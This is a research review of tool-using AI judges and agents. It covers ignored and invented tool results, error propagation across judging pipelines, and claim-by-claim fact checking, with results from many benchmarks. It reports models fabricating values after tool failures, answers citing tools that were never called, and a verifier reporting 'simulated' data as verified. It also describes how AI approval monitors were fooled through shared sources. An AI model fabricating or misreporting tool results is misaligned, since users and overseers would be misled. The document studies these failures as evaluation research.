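| Ignored result | Called the tool but did not use the returned data | 0.7–5.5% | 11.2% | 30.4% |
| Fabricated content | Called the tool but added invented details | 0.1–2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Needless call | Called a tool on a task that didn't need one | 0–1.6% | 77.7% | 98.4% |

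The first three rows are percentages of the tasks that need a tool. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly on 86.3% of these tasks.

Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool more often than it ignored a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, skipped the tool on 15.6% of the tasks and ignored the result on 4.4%. A model can't ignore a result it never requested, so the rate of ignoring results is higher if we count only the tasks on which it called the tool. That rate rises from 5.5% to 6.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 30% to 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most models therefore usually used a surprising value once they had it.

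A fixed rule and two model judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, assigned the labels by majority vote. The rule checks, among other things, whether the answer contains the returned value, so it can miss a correct paraphrase. Both judges received the same record of each run, but Qwen's prompt had it go through the possible labels in order, while GLM's had it cite evidence from the record first. Together the judges outvoted the rule in 8.4% of cases.

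The two judges agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.77). For ignored results, agreement among all three raters was only 0.53 on a similar scale, partly because such scores tend to be low for rare labels. Agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct, since both judges may make the same mistake. The label "ignored result" covers both a model that never used the value and one that read it and rejected it as wrong.

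Judged by the rule alone, the median model of the 17 ignored 12.2% of tool results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Models may have memorized share prices and market values more strongly than the cybersecurity facts, but the benchmark can't confirm that an incorrect value came from memory.

### Citing a tool for something it did not return

A judge's statement that a tool supports its verdict is weak evidence that it used the tool. Two other models in ToolFailBench made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed one, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. For one of them, the lack of valid calls may have been partly due to the software that reads tool calls.

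*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the study of unusable tool results described in the previous section, also measured how often models invent a value. In one example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value `#Zx!!`. Sethi counts it as fabrication if the model invents a balance of $4,182.30, and also if it reports `#Zx!!` as the balance. So the fabrication rate includes some cases where the model repeated an unusable value that the tool returned.

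Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated a value in 13.95% of 688 cases when instructed to base its answer on the tool's output, and in 8.43% without that instruction. With the instruction, 23.3% of responses to corrupted values were dishonest, compared with 3.5% when the output broke off before the value, perhaps because the gap was easier to see. Only one of the study's 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

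Sethi used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the responses. Some users asked for information that the tool was never meant to provide, and the agent truthfully said so, but the judge labelled such refusals dishonest. A human annotator checked ten of these labels and confirmed none, so Sethi left all 336 questions of this type out of the main results.

Both studies tested agents that answer questions. A judge also has to call a tool, read the result and report it, so researchers can check its log for the same failures. For example, software could search the town's page for the name that a judge claims to have found there. Judges may fail at different rates, because they also see the answer they are grading. An answer of "Jonas Lind" agrees with the website and may help the judge accept the change, while "Anna Berg" agrees with the judge's memory and may strengthen the false belief. Neither study tested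 this or measured how often an ignored or invented result leads to a wrong verdict.

### When resistance is justified

A judge should sometimes reject what a tool returns. If a web page claimed that Joyce John II was the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, a judge that remembered Buffon would be right to doubt it. Such doubt was an error in the experiment by Lee and colleagues only because the judge's task was to grade by the reference. The calculation in the previous section shows that a strong prior should outweigh a weak source. The judges also, sensibly, resisted the reference more on settled facts than on facts that change quickly.

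A judge's belief about a changeable fact becomes less reliable with time. Suppose a judge was 99% certain at its cutoff that Anna Berg was the mayor of a town. The town elects a mayor every four years, and half of the elections bring in someone new. If the judge doesn't know the election dates, it should put the chance of a new mayor within 18 months of its cutoff at about 19%, so after 18 months it should be only about 80% certain that Berg is still mayor. A recently dated page on the town's own website is better evidence than that, but an undated blog post might not be.

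Counting how often a judge rejects tool results can't separate justified resistance from error. An experimenter has to record the judge's verdict without the tool, then supply a result that is known to be right or wrong:

| Judge's first belief | Tool result is right | Tool result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No conflict | Keeping the belief is correct |
| Wrong | Keeping the belief is an error | The judge needs another source |

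The useful measures are the share of false beliefs that the judge corrects and the share of true beliefs that it keeps. A judge that never revises a belief corrects 0% of the false ones and keeps 100% of the true ones, and a judge that always follows the tool gets the reverse. To do well on both measures, the judge needs cues that distinguish good results from bad ones, such as a date or the name of the source. If the right and wrong results look equally trustworthy, the experiment can't test whether the judge weighs evidence well.

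Changing only the date in the question is a good control. An experimenter could keep the same page from the town's website and ask who was mayor in June 2025, then who is mayor now. The answer "Jonas Lind" is wrong for the first question and right for the second. A judge that follows the page but ignores its date will pass the answer both times, and a judge that relies on its memory will fail it both times. Only a judge that uses the date will get both verdicts right.

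Shah and colleagues used this kind of control when testing whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. For each of 48 standards that had been replaced, they asked about dates before and after the replacement. They also included older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, to catch judges that object to any old document. A judge got credit for finding an error only if it gave the right reason.

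The results show that a judge can reject correct evidence because of another source, as well as because of its own memory. The judges saw descriptions of the old and new standards. In some runs, they also saw a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed 24 of the replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Descriptions only | With the incomplete record |
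|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three judges again caught most of what they had started to miss, but they also flagged more standards that were still in force.

In most of the missed cases, the judges reported no problem, so it was unclear whether they had detected the conflict. Shah and colleagues then gave the judges the option to reply that a record conflicts with the evidence. With this option, Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had detected many of them. The other judges rarely or never used the option.

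## Errors that add up across stages: WebDevJudge

Many tool-using judges divide the work among several models. One model decides what to check, another runs the checks, and a third turns the results into a verdict. Errors can arise at any stage and carry into later ones.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge of this kind on 654 pairs of web pages. In each pair, two models had each built a page for the same request, such as a site for book reviews. Experts tried both pages and recorded which was better, or a tie. They used a checklist that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the request, with about 30 yes-or-no items on average. Two experts agreed on about 90% of a sample of pairs when they used such checklists, but on only 65% in a trial without them.

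The judging pipeline has three stages:

1. The planner lists what to test. Li and colleagues used the experts' checklists as the plan. The items cover the purpose of the page, its visible elements and its interactive features.
2. The executor is UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model that operates a screen from screenshots. It looks for each visible element and tries each feature, with a limit of 5 actions for a simple task and 15 for a complex one.
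3. The summariser works out the share of items passed in each of the three groups. It gives these shares weights of 1, 3 and 2 and adds them up. The page with the higher total wins.

| Judge | Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One page at a time, checklist | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | One page at a time, same checklist | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One page at a time, same checklist | 66.3% |
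| GPT-4.1 | One page at a time, ratings from 1 to 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Both pages together, ratings from 1 to 5 | 70.3% |
| People | Both pages together | 84.6% |

The pipeline scores each page separately, which is harder than comparing two pages directly, so its 60.6% isn't very comparable to GPT-4.1's 70.3% or people's 84.6%. On direct comparisons, people scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's 60.9% does come from single pages, but with ratings instead of a checklist. The closest match for the pipeline is a model that reads each page's code and fills in the same checklist, and the pipeline scores 4 to 6 points lower than that model.

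When the pipeline used only the items on the page's purpose, it agreed with the experts on 39.5% of pairs, below the 42.2% that a judge would reach by always preferring the second page. There are fewer than four of these purpose items on average, so two pages will often get equal scores, and the pipeline probably produced many ties where the experts picked a winner.

The experts used the same checklists as the judge, which may also inflate the agreement figures. If Gemini left an important requirement off a checklist, the experts and the judge could both overlook it and still agree.

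Li and colleagues attribute the pipeline's weak result to errors that build up across its stages. Some plans are too vague to distinguish two pages, and others are so specific that a page fails over a harmless variation. For example, one checklist asked for a row of star ratings labelled "Demonstration", but the page labelled its row "Presentation". A person accepted the row as equivalent. A code-reading judge and the browser agent rejected it, although Li and colleagues had told the judges to accept equivalent features.

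But the pipeline also uses a different model from the code-reading judges and is not given the source code. The missing code matters, because GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 60.9% to 54.6% when it rated single pages from a screenshot alone. Li and colleagues did not replace one stage at a time with a person, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from each stage, or whether chaining them causes any of it.

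### A missed button becomes a defect of the page

Li and colleagues built a second dataset, WebDevJudge-Unit, to examine single checks. It has 502 small tasks, such as clicking a tab, each with an expected result. An annotator tried every task on the live page and found that 279 worked and 223 did not. The judge has to decide whether each task works. The counts in this table follow from the published precision and recall.

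| Judge | Precision | Recall | Working features failed | Broken features passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, operates the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 83 (30%) | 42 (19%) |
| GPT-4.1, reads the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 28 (10%) | 97 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, reads the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 18 (6%) | 114 (51%) |

UI-TARS and GPT-4.1 each make 125 errors, for the same accuracy of 75.1%, but they err in opposite directions. A model that reads the code may judge that a button works because the code contains a function for it. The browser agent can see what happens after a click, but it first has to find the button.

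In one case, the agent did not notice a page's "regenerate" button in the screenshot and reported that the task was impossible. In the full pipeline, an error like this would go through all three stages.

The planner correctly asks for a working regenerate button. The executor misses the button and reports the task as not feasible. It must report either feasible or not feasible, even if it runs out of actions, so the summariser receives the same result whether the button is broken or the executor failed to find it. The report is also plausible, because missing elements account for 31% of the tasks in WebDevJudge-Unit that really don't work. The summariser then counts the item as failed.

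One such mistake can reverse a preference. Suppose the checklist has 16 visible elements and 10 interactive features, which is close to the average. Page A passes every item, and page B lacks only one visible element. The maximum score is 6, so A should get 6.00 and B should get 3 × 15/16 + 3 = 5.81. If the agent misses A's regenerate button, A's share of interactive items falls to 0.9 and its score falls to 5.80, just below B's.

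### When every check must pass

The WebDevJudge pipeline averages its results, so a single error often changes the score only slightly. Other judges accept work only if it passes every required check, so small error rates add up quickly. For example, a judge may split a text into claims and require all of them to be true.

Suppose there are ten required checks, and each wrongly fails sound work 5% of the time. The probability that sound work fails at least one is

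$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

In testing, the browser agent wrongly failed 30% of its checks on working features. At that rate, a page with ten working features would pass all ten checks only about 3% of the time.

Now suppose that the work has one defect, and that the check for it misses it 20% of the time. The work passes only if that check misses the defect and none of the other nine gives a false alarm:

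$$0.2 \times 0.95^9 = 0.13$$

The false-accept rate is below 20%, but only because the judge sometimes rejects the work over an unrelated false alarm. In those cases the verdict is correct, but the report lists a working feature as broken and omits the one that is actually broken.

Both results assume that the checks fail independently, meaning that a false reject on one check doesn't change the chance of a false reject on another. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about an agent's steps in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right falls below one half at 69 steps. They caution that the true figure can be much higher or lower if the steps are dependent.

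Checks on a single page are unlikely to be independent. If the page loads too slowly for the agent, every check will fail. The table shows how this dependence affects the ten-check example. Each check has a 5% false-reject rate in all three columns, and only the cause of the false rejects changes.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work fails | 40% | 21% | 5% |
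| Work with one defect passes | 13% | 17% | 20% |

In the middle column, slow loading makes all ten checks fail in 3% of runs, and each check otherwise gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. In the last column, slow loading makes all ten checks fail in 5% of runs, and there are no other false alarms. Shared errors therefore make the judge less strict. They also make its wrong verdicts look better supported, because the log lists ten failures with a single cause.

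Shared errors do more damage when two checks look for the same defect. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that the first and second check miss it, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

If two checks each miss 20% of defects independently, 4% of defects get past both. But if the second check misses 80% of the defects that the first one missed, 16% get past both, so the second check adds little. Wang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy doesn't reveal this overlap. A developer has to measure the second check on the cases that the first one got wrong.

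### DevAI: what each module adds, and why memory hurt

Extra stages can also improve a judge if they bring in evidence it would otherwise lack. The original *Agent-as-a-Judge* paper (Zhuge et al., 2024) measured this on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts graded the work of three coding agents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often the judge agreed with that consensus about OpenHands, one of the coding agents, as the researchers added modules.

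| Module added | What it does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether a requirement is met | 65.0% |
| Graph | Maps the project's files and how they depend on one another | 76.0% |
| Read | Opens files, including images and documents | 82.2% |
| Locate | Finds the file or folder that a requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Retrieve | Picks out relevant passages from the coding agent's trajectory | 90.2% |

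The experts considered 42.9% of the requirements met when they judged each one separately, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 57.1% of the time. A judge with only the "ask" module did just 8 points better. Most of the improvement came from modules that helped the judge find and open the right file. Because Zhuge and colleagues added the modules in a fixed order, the gain from "locate" may depend on "graph" and "read" already being present. After they added "retrieve", the judge agreed with the experts on one fewer requirement, which is too small a difference to matter, and they report that the module helped with the other two coding agents.

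The best version in the table still got about 35 verdicts wrong. Its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancelled out, so its overall figure for OpenHands, 42.6% of requirements met, almost exactly matched the experts' figure.

Zhuge and colleagues had also built modules for planning, code search and memory, but left them out of the final judge. Planning made the judge unstable, and the projects were too small to need the search module. The memory module, which stored earlier verdicts for the judge to build on, made the judge worse because, according to the researchers, one wrong verdict could lead to more.

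One DevAI task shows how this could happen. The coding agent has to write a script that hides text in images, save images at 1080p, and create some that contain the word "FUTURE". Suppose the judge looks in the wrong folder and records that there is no script. When it moves on to the images, it finds that note in its memory and concludes that the script can't have produced them. Without the note, it might have opened the images and accepted them.

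Memory can increase a judge's total errors even when it usually helps, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge without memory gets 10% of requirements wrong. With memory, it gets 7% wrong as long as all its stored verdicts are right, but 30% wrong once it has stored an error. Over ten requirements, the judge makes an average of 1 error without memory and 1.3 with it.

Under DevAI's stricter way of scoring, one error can also affect other requirements, because a requirement counts as met only if its prerequisites are met. If a judge wrongly rejects the image script, all three requirements count as unmet, even if it judges the images correctly. The stricter scoring lowers OpenHands' score from 42.9% to 28.7% in the experts' grading.

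### How far a planted error travels

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) introduces AgentProp-Bench, which measures how often an early error reaches the final answer. It tests agents that do tasks, not judges. The researchers changed one detail in the agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong value. For a question about the weather in London, for example, they might change the city to Manchester.

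In 158 runs, the altered call went through and had a visible effect. The final answer was wrong in 123 of them, or 78%. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and they were too strict compared with 100 human labels. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 62%.

The agents often failed without a planted error, so the error does not explain all of these wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was right on 24.4% of unaltered tasks and 16.2% of tasks with an injected error, while o3-mini was right on 36.0% and 24.3%. These drops of about 8 and 12 percentage points are a better guide to the damage than the 78%. However, one model, DeepSeek-V3, did better with the injections, which suggests that the two sets of tasks were not fully comparable.

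The benchmark measures separately whether an agent rejects a bad value before the call runs and whether an agent that accepts one still reaches the right answer. GPT-4.1-nano rejected 37.5% of the injected values but recovered from only 1 of the 35 that visibly took effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 95%, which left only two runs for measuring recovery. The two abilities showed no clear correlation across nine models, but with so few models, only a very strong correlation would have been visible.

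If judges are similar, a pipeline that is good at rejecting malformed test plans may still be poor at detecting that a finished test examined the wrong page, so developers would need to test both abilities.

### One source for both worker and judge

A judge can also repeat an error from the work it grades. In the earlier museum example, the agent and the judge might both find the outdated opening hours, and the judge would confirm the agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues use an outdated source shared by agent and judge to illustrate why a judge helps most when it reads evidence the agent did not use.

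Ordinary tests of a judge can miss this problem. Suppose a judge missed 20% of the errors that researchers planted in a test. If an agent then gives ten wrong answers, we would expect the judge to accept two of them. But if seven of the ten come from an outdated page that the judge also consults, it accepts all seven and, on average, 0.6 of the other three, for a total of 7.6, nearly four times the expected number.

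Using a different model as the judge doesn't help if it reads the same page. Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, studied AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable method of fooling them worked through a source that several monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

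Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. No agent mentioned the contradiction in 41 of those 68 runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence in time and succeed. The annotator was a language model, Claude, whose agreement with people was not checked. In the runs that had an earlier human label, Claude's choice of where the error began was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The two labels measure slightly different things, so some disagreement is expected.

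### Containing an error

#### A third outcome

The most direct remedy for the regenerate button problem is to let the executor report "could not test". Suppose that, in the example with ten checks, four-fifths of the false rejects are really failures to operate the page, and the software can detect them. Each check then has a 4% chance of returning "could not test" and a 1% chance of a false reject. Sound work wrongly fails 10% of the time instead of 40%. Another 31% of it is left unresolved, and the judge has to test it some other way or refer it to a person.

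The agent may not recognize that it has failed, because it did not detect the button. Software could apply the label automatically, for example whenever the agent reaches its action limit without clicking the control in question. Li and colleagues did not test a third outcome, so its effect on their pipeline is unknown. VeriCUA, described earlier, has a similar category for unresolved items and sends them back for another inspection.

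#### Retries

A retry would help if the agent missed the button by chance. If the browser agent's errors were independent between attempts, retrying once after each failure would cut its false rejects from 30% to 9%. Like rerunning only failed tests, this would also make the judge more lenient, raising the share of broken features that pass from 19% to 34%. If the agent can't recognise that style of button, searching the page's code for "regenerate" would be more useful than looking at the same screenshot again. Li and colleagues did not test retries either.

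#### A second kind of evidence

WebDevJudge also tests a combination of the two kinds of judge. A model reads the code and fills in the whole checklist, and the browser agent tries the interactive features. An interactive item passes if either the model or the agent passes it. So if the agent fails to find a button but the model finds it in the code, the agent's failure doesn't count against the page.

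This raised agreement from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3, a small net gain of about eight pairs each time. But if the errors of GPT-4.1 and the browser agent were independent, the rates from WebDevJudge-Unit imply that the rule would fail only 3% of working features but pass 54% of broken ones. That would make it a poor rule for deciding whether a single page is ready to use. It may still help with comparisons, because wrongly passing the same item on both pages leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

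#### Checks between stages

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* tests software that monitors an agent as it works and can stop it from answering. The software counts tool errors, looks for words such as "invalid" or "missing" in the agent's reasoning, and checks whether the numbers in the answer appear in a tool result. In 600 paired runs, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%. It prevented 163 errors, but 25 answers that were acceptable without it became wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the change from 44.5% to 43.2% was not significant.

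The result for GPT-4o-mini is less certain than it looks. The researchers scored these runs by matching words against the reference answer, and elsewhere in the study this method's agreement with human labels was barely better than chance. The monitor can also make the agent abstain, so wrong answers can decrease without correct answers increasing.

A more basic remedy is to let evidence reach the verdict by more than one route. Wang and colleagues cite *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues corrupted messages between agents. Teams that worked in a sequence or a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while flat teams completed 53%, because the correct evidence could still arrive by another path. In a pipeline like WebDevJudge's, the summariser would get the screenshots as well as the executor's conclusions.

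#### Removing the error

An agent that notices an error can still fail if the false belief stays in the record. Of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 34 included some response to the error, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

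A simple model with assumed rates illustrates how much recovery could matter. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run that contains an error also has a 25% chance per step of removing it, about 60% survive.

A judge must be able to trace which later conclusions depend on an error to remove it completely. Wang and colleagues propose storing each fact with its source, when it was observed and the conclusions drawn from it, so that correcting the fact also cancels those conclusions. In the DevAI example, the note that the script is missing would include the folder the judge searched. When the judge later found the script elsewhere, it would withdraw the note and look at the images again.

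## Checking a research report claim by claim

AI research agents write reports that can contain hundreds of factual statements, only some of which link to a source. A judge that reads the whole report at once can easily miss a false statement, so many judges split the text into small claims and check each one. As in WebDevJudge's pipeline, a mistake in one step can carry into the next.

An influential early example is SAFE, from *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024). SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, and sets aside facts irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google several times for each remaining fact and decides whether the snippets in the search results support it.

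Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers who had labelled about 16,000 facts from biographies. SAFE and the workers agreed on 72% of them. The researchers then rechecked 100 of the disagreements using the wider web, whereas the workers had used only Wikipedia. SAFE was right in 76 and the workers in 19. If the sample is representative, SAFE's accuracy was at most about 93%, and lower if SAFE and the workers sometimes made the same mistake.

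To see what can go wrong at each step, suppose a report on sleep apps says, "The SleepWell app grew out of a printed workbook. In a 2022 trial of 412 people, it helped adults with mild insomnia fall asleep about a third faster [4]." The judge has to check the second sentence. The trial had 421 participants, not 412, but the rest of the sentence is true.

### Splitting the sentence

A good split produces three claims:

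- The trial took place in 2022.
- The trial had 412 participants.
- It helped adults with mild insomnia fall asleep about a third faster.

A careless split shortens the last claim to "It helped adults fall asleep about a third faster". Everyone in the trial had mild insomnia, so the trial doesn't show this, and a strict judge will reject a statement that was correct in the report. Losing a qualifier can also hide an error. If the report had wrongly said "severe insomnia", the shortened claim would omit the mistake, and a lenient judge might accept it.

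*VetScore* (2026), which describes a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports that a manual review of 120 splits found faults in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three left a claim only partly split, two contained a word such as "it" without saying what it referred to, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these splits and repeating the checks changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120.

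It isn't always obvious how many claims a sentence contains. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT's claim count differed from the human annotators' count for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT split 48 of these sentences into more claims than the annotators did and 18 into fewer.

### Making each claim stand alone

The third claim still begins with "It", which refers to the app. If a model replaces "It" with "The workbook", the judge will look for a trial of the workbook, find none and reject the claim. Later steps are unlikely to catch the mistake, because "The workbook helped adults with mild insomnia fall asleep about a third faster" is a clear and complete sentence. The judge can detect the error only by going back to the report.

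A claim may also need a source cited elsewhere in the report. Suppose the next sentence is "The effect lasted six months", with no citation. The checker in *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for earlier sentences that the claim depends on and uses their citations, so here it would open source [4].

Han and colleagues argue that their system tolerates mistakes at this step, because it accepts a claim only if the page it finds supports the claim. This limits false accepts but not false rejects, because the checker will mark a correct claim "not supported" if it connects the claim to the wrong page.

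### Opening the source

Now suppose source [4] is on a website that blocks automated visitors. The judge receives an error page and marks all three claims as unsupported. This verdict is misleading because the judge never saw the evidence.

The judges in Gou, Huang and colleagues' *Mind2Web 2* (2025) can make this error because their Verifier component is instructed to answer "not supported" if a cited page is irrelevant, invalid or inaccessible. The benchmark has 130 tasks that require long web searches, and each task has its own judge, a Python script that a model drafted and people corrected. An Extractor takes details such as names, prices and links from an agent's answer, and the Verifier compares a statement with the text and screenshots of the cited page. Both components use OpenAI's o4-mini.

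The rule makes sense for invented links, which are a real fault in an answer. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent opened the correct page for one task but cited an address that differed from the page's by a few words. Gou and colleagues avoid penalising answers for blocked pages by saving copies of the cited pages before judging and having people open the blocked ones by hand. A fully automatic judge would need a separate "could not open" verdict.

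A page can also load without showing all its evidence. To test the judges, a person who knew the tasks but had not worked on the judges repeated 720 of their checks, and disagreed with 35 verdicts. An experienced developer of the judges then reviewed the disagreements with this person:

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake by the human evaluator | 27 |
| Evidence in a collapsed section of the page, which the automatic capture missed | 4 |
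| Verifier too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| Two cited sources gave different years | 1 |

Gou and colleagues count the four capture failures and three Verifier mistakes as errors, which gives an accuracy of 99.03%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they rechecked only the disagreements and a developer of the judges helped settle them. The judges also had an advantage over a general report checker, because people knew in advance what each task required and could adapt the checks to it. However, the tasks and judges together took at least 1,000 hours of work.

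### Deciding whether the source supports the claim

Suppose the judge opens source [4] and finds the sentence "SleepWell is designed to help adults with mild insomnia fall asleep faster". This mentions the app, the patients and the effect, but it describes the app's purpose, not a trial result. A judge that accepts this sentence as support would accept the claim even if the trial had failed. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject the claim after reading only a search snippet that leaves out the result.

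In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found both tendencies when they tested checkers on 621 sentences from 15 research reports. All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences rejected | Unsupported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
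| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 24% |

Based on the figures, about 61% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE's method suits simple facts about a person's life better than technical claims, whose evidence may be spread across a whole paper. When SAFE can't find a matching snippet, it tends to answer "unsupported". GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, tends to accept sources that merely cover the same topic as the claim.

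SAFE's score also depends on how Huang and colleagues combined its verdicts. They counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If every sentence had three facts and SAFE's errors were independent, accepting 74% of true facts would mean accepting only 41% of supported sentences.

DeepFact-Eval, the paper's own checker, summarises the documents it finds and then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. This costs $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 and the accuracy to 76.3%.

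The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because it helped to produce the labels. Experts first labelled the sentences alone, then revised their labels over three rounds after reading an AI checker's reasons. DeepFact-Eval was the checker in two of those rounds. The revisions did raise the experts' accuracy, from 60.8% to 90.9% on 143 hidden test claims with known answers. But 120 of those claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts' first labels would therefore have been a poor standard for testing a judge.

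### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the judge correctly accepts the year and the effect in the SleepWell sentence and rejects the number of participants. Averaging the three verdicts gives the sentence a score of two-thirds. The sentence would get the same score if the number were right and the app had no effect, although that error would matter far more to the reader. Requiring every claim to pass doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the sentence fails in both.

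The judges in *Mind2Web 2* handle this by marking some requirements as critical. They arrange the requirements in a tree, with 50 nodes on average, and work upwards from the individual checks. Each parent's score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical part scores below 1} \\ \text{average of the non-critical parts} & \text{otherwise, if there are any} \\ 1 & \text{if all parts are critical and pass} \end{cases}$$

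If the claim about the effect is critical and the other two are not, a sentence with the wrong number of participants scores 0.5, and one with a false claim about the effect scores 0. But if the judge wrongly rejects a critical claim, the score also falls to 0, however many other claims it checked correctly.

Someone still has to decide which claims are critical. The person who tested the judges approved all 15 scoring trees they reviewed, but had suggestions about how strictly two of them should award partial credit. *VetScore* sets the weights by risk instead. In veterinary advice, for example, a wrong dose is more likely to harm an animal than a wrong publication date.

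### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Checking smaller claims doesn't always produce better verdicts. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites SAFE and an earlier system, ProgramFC, as evidence that splitting claims helps, and *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025) as evidence that splitting them too finely can cause errors. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into individual facts, usually two to four, had almost no effect on GPT-4's accuracy and mixed effects on specialised checkers. It also made checking two to four times as expensive.

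The benefit of splitting a claim seems to depend on whether the judge gets suitable evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the checker received the same evidence for every part, splitting did not improve results on two of the datasets. In the SleepWell example, splitting would be more useful if the judge looked up the number of participants in the trial's methods section and the effect in its results than if it read the same short summary three times.

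The best size for a claim also depends on the model that checks it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, did not perform best on the smallest claims. But claims can also be too large. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes accepted a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. DeepFact-Eval checks whole sentences to avoid errors from imperfect splitting, so it has to guard against accepting sentences that are only partly supported.

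Another option is to split up the checking instead of the text. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) describes DeepVerifier, which asks small questions about likely weaknesses in an agent's answer. Without these questions, the verifier tended to solve the whole task again, so it could repeat the original agent's mistakes. About 87% of the answers it flagged were wrong, but it missed many other wrong answers. The full system's F1 score was 12% to 48% higher than those of versions with a component removed.

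### Planting failures in research records: REFLECT

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by planting failures in the records and reports of research agents. A language model edited one step or passage to introduce a particular failure and left the rest unchanged. For example, it swapped two citation numbers in one report, and in another it replaced "selenate" with "selenite", a different selenium compound. Two annotators then confirmed that only the edited version contained the intended failure and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.86).

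Each judge scored the original and the edited version separately, and was correct if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the best results when judges scored a whole record or report.

| Type of failure | Pairs | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Report quality | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

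These scores are low, but a tie counts as an error. A judge that never notices the edit and gives both versions the same score gets 0%, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than guessing. Some edits were also very small. One changed only "admits" to "admit", and a judge that scores a long report from 1 to 5 could reasonably ignore that.

The published prompts include the question, the agent's record and a request for a score, but no tools. The judges therefore appear to have read records of tool calls without being able to make calls themselves. A judge with tools might do better because it could open the cited page or look up the selenium compound, but REFLECT doesn't test this.

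GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 structural tool-use failures, in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool. It detected 55.2% of the faithfulness failures, such as a wrong value in a search request, and 37.0% of the grounding failures, in which a claim had no support in the retrieved sources or cited the wrong source. Grounding failures are probably harder to detect because the judge has to find the relevant source in a long record and compare it with the claim, whereas it can recognise an unsuitable tool by comparing the tool's name with the request.

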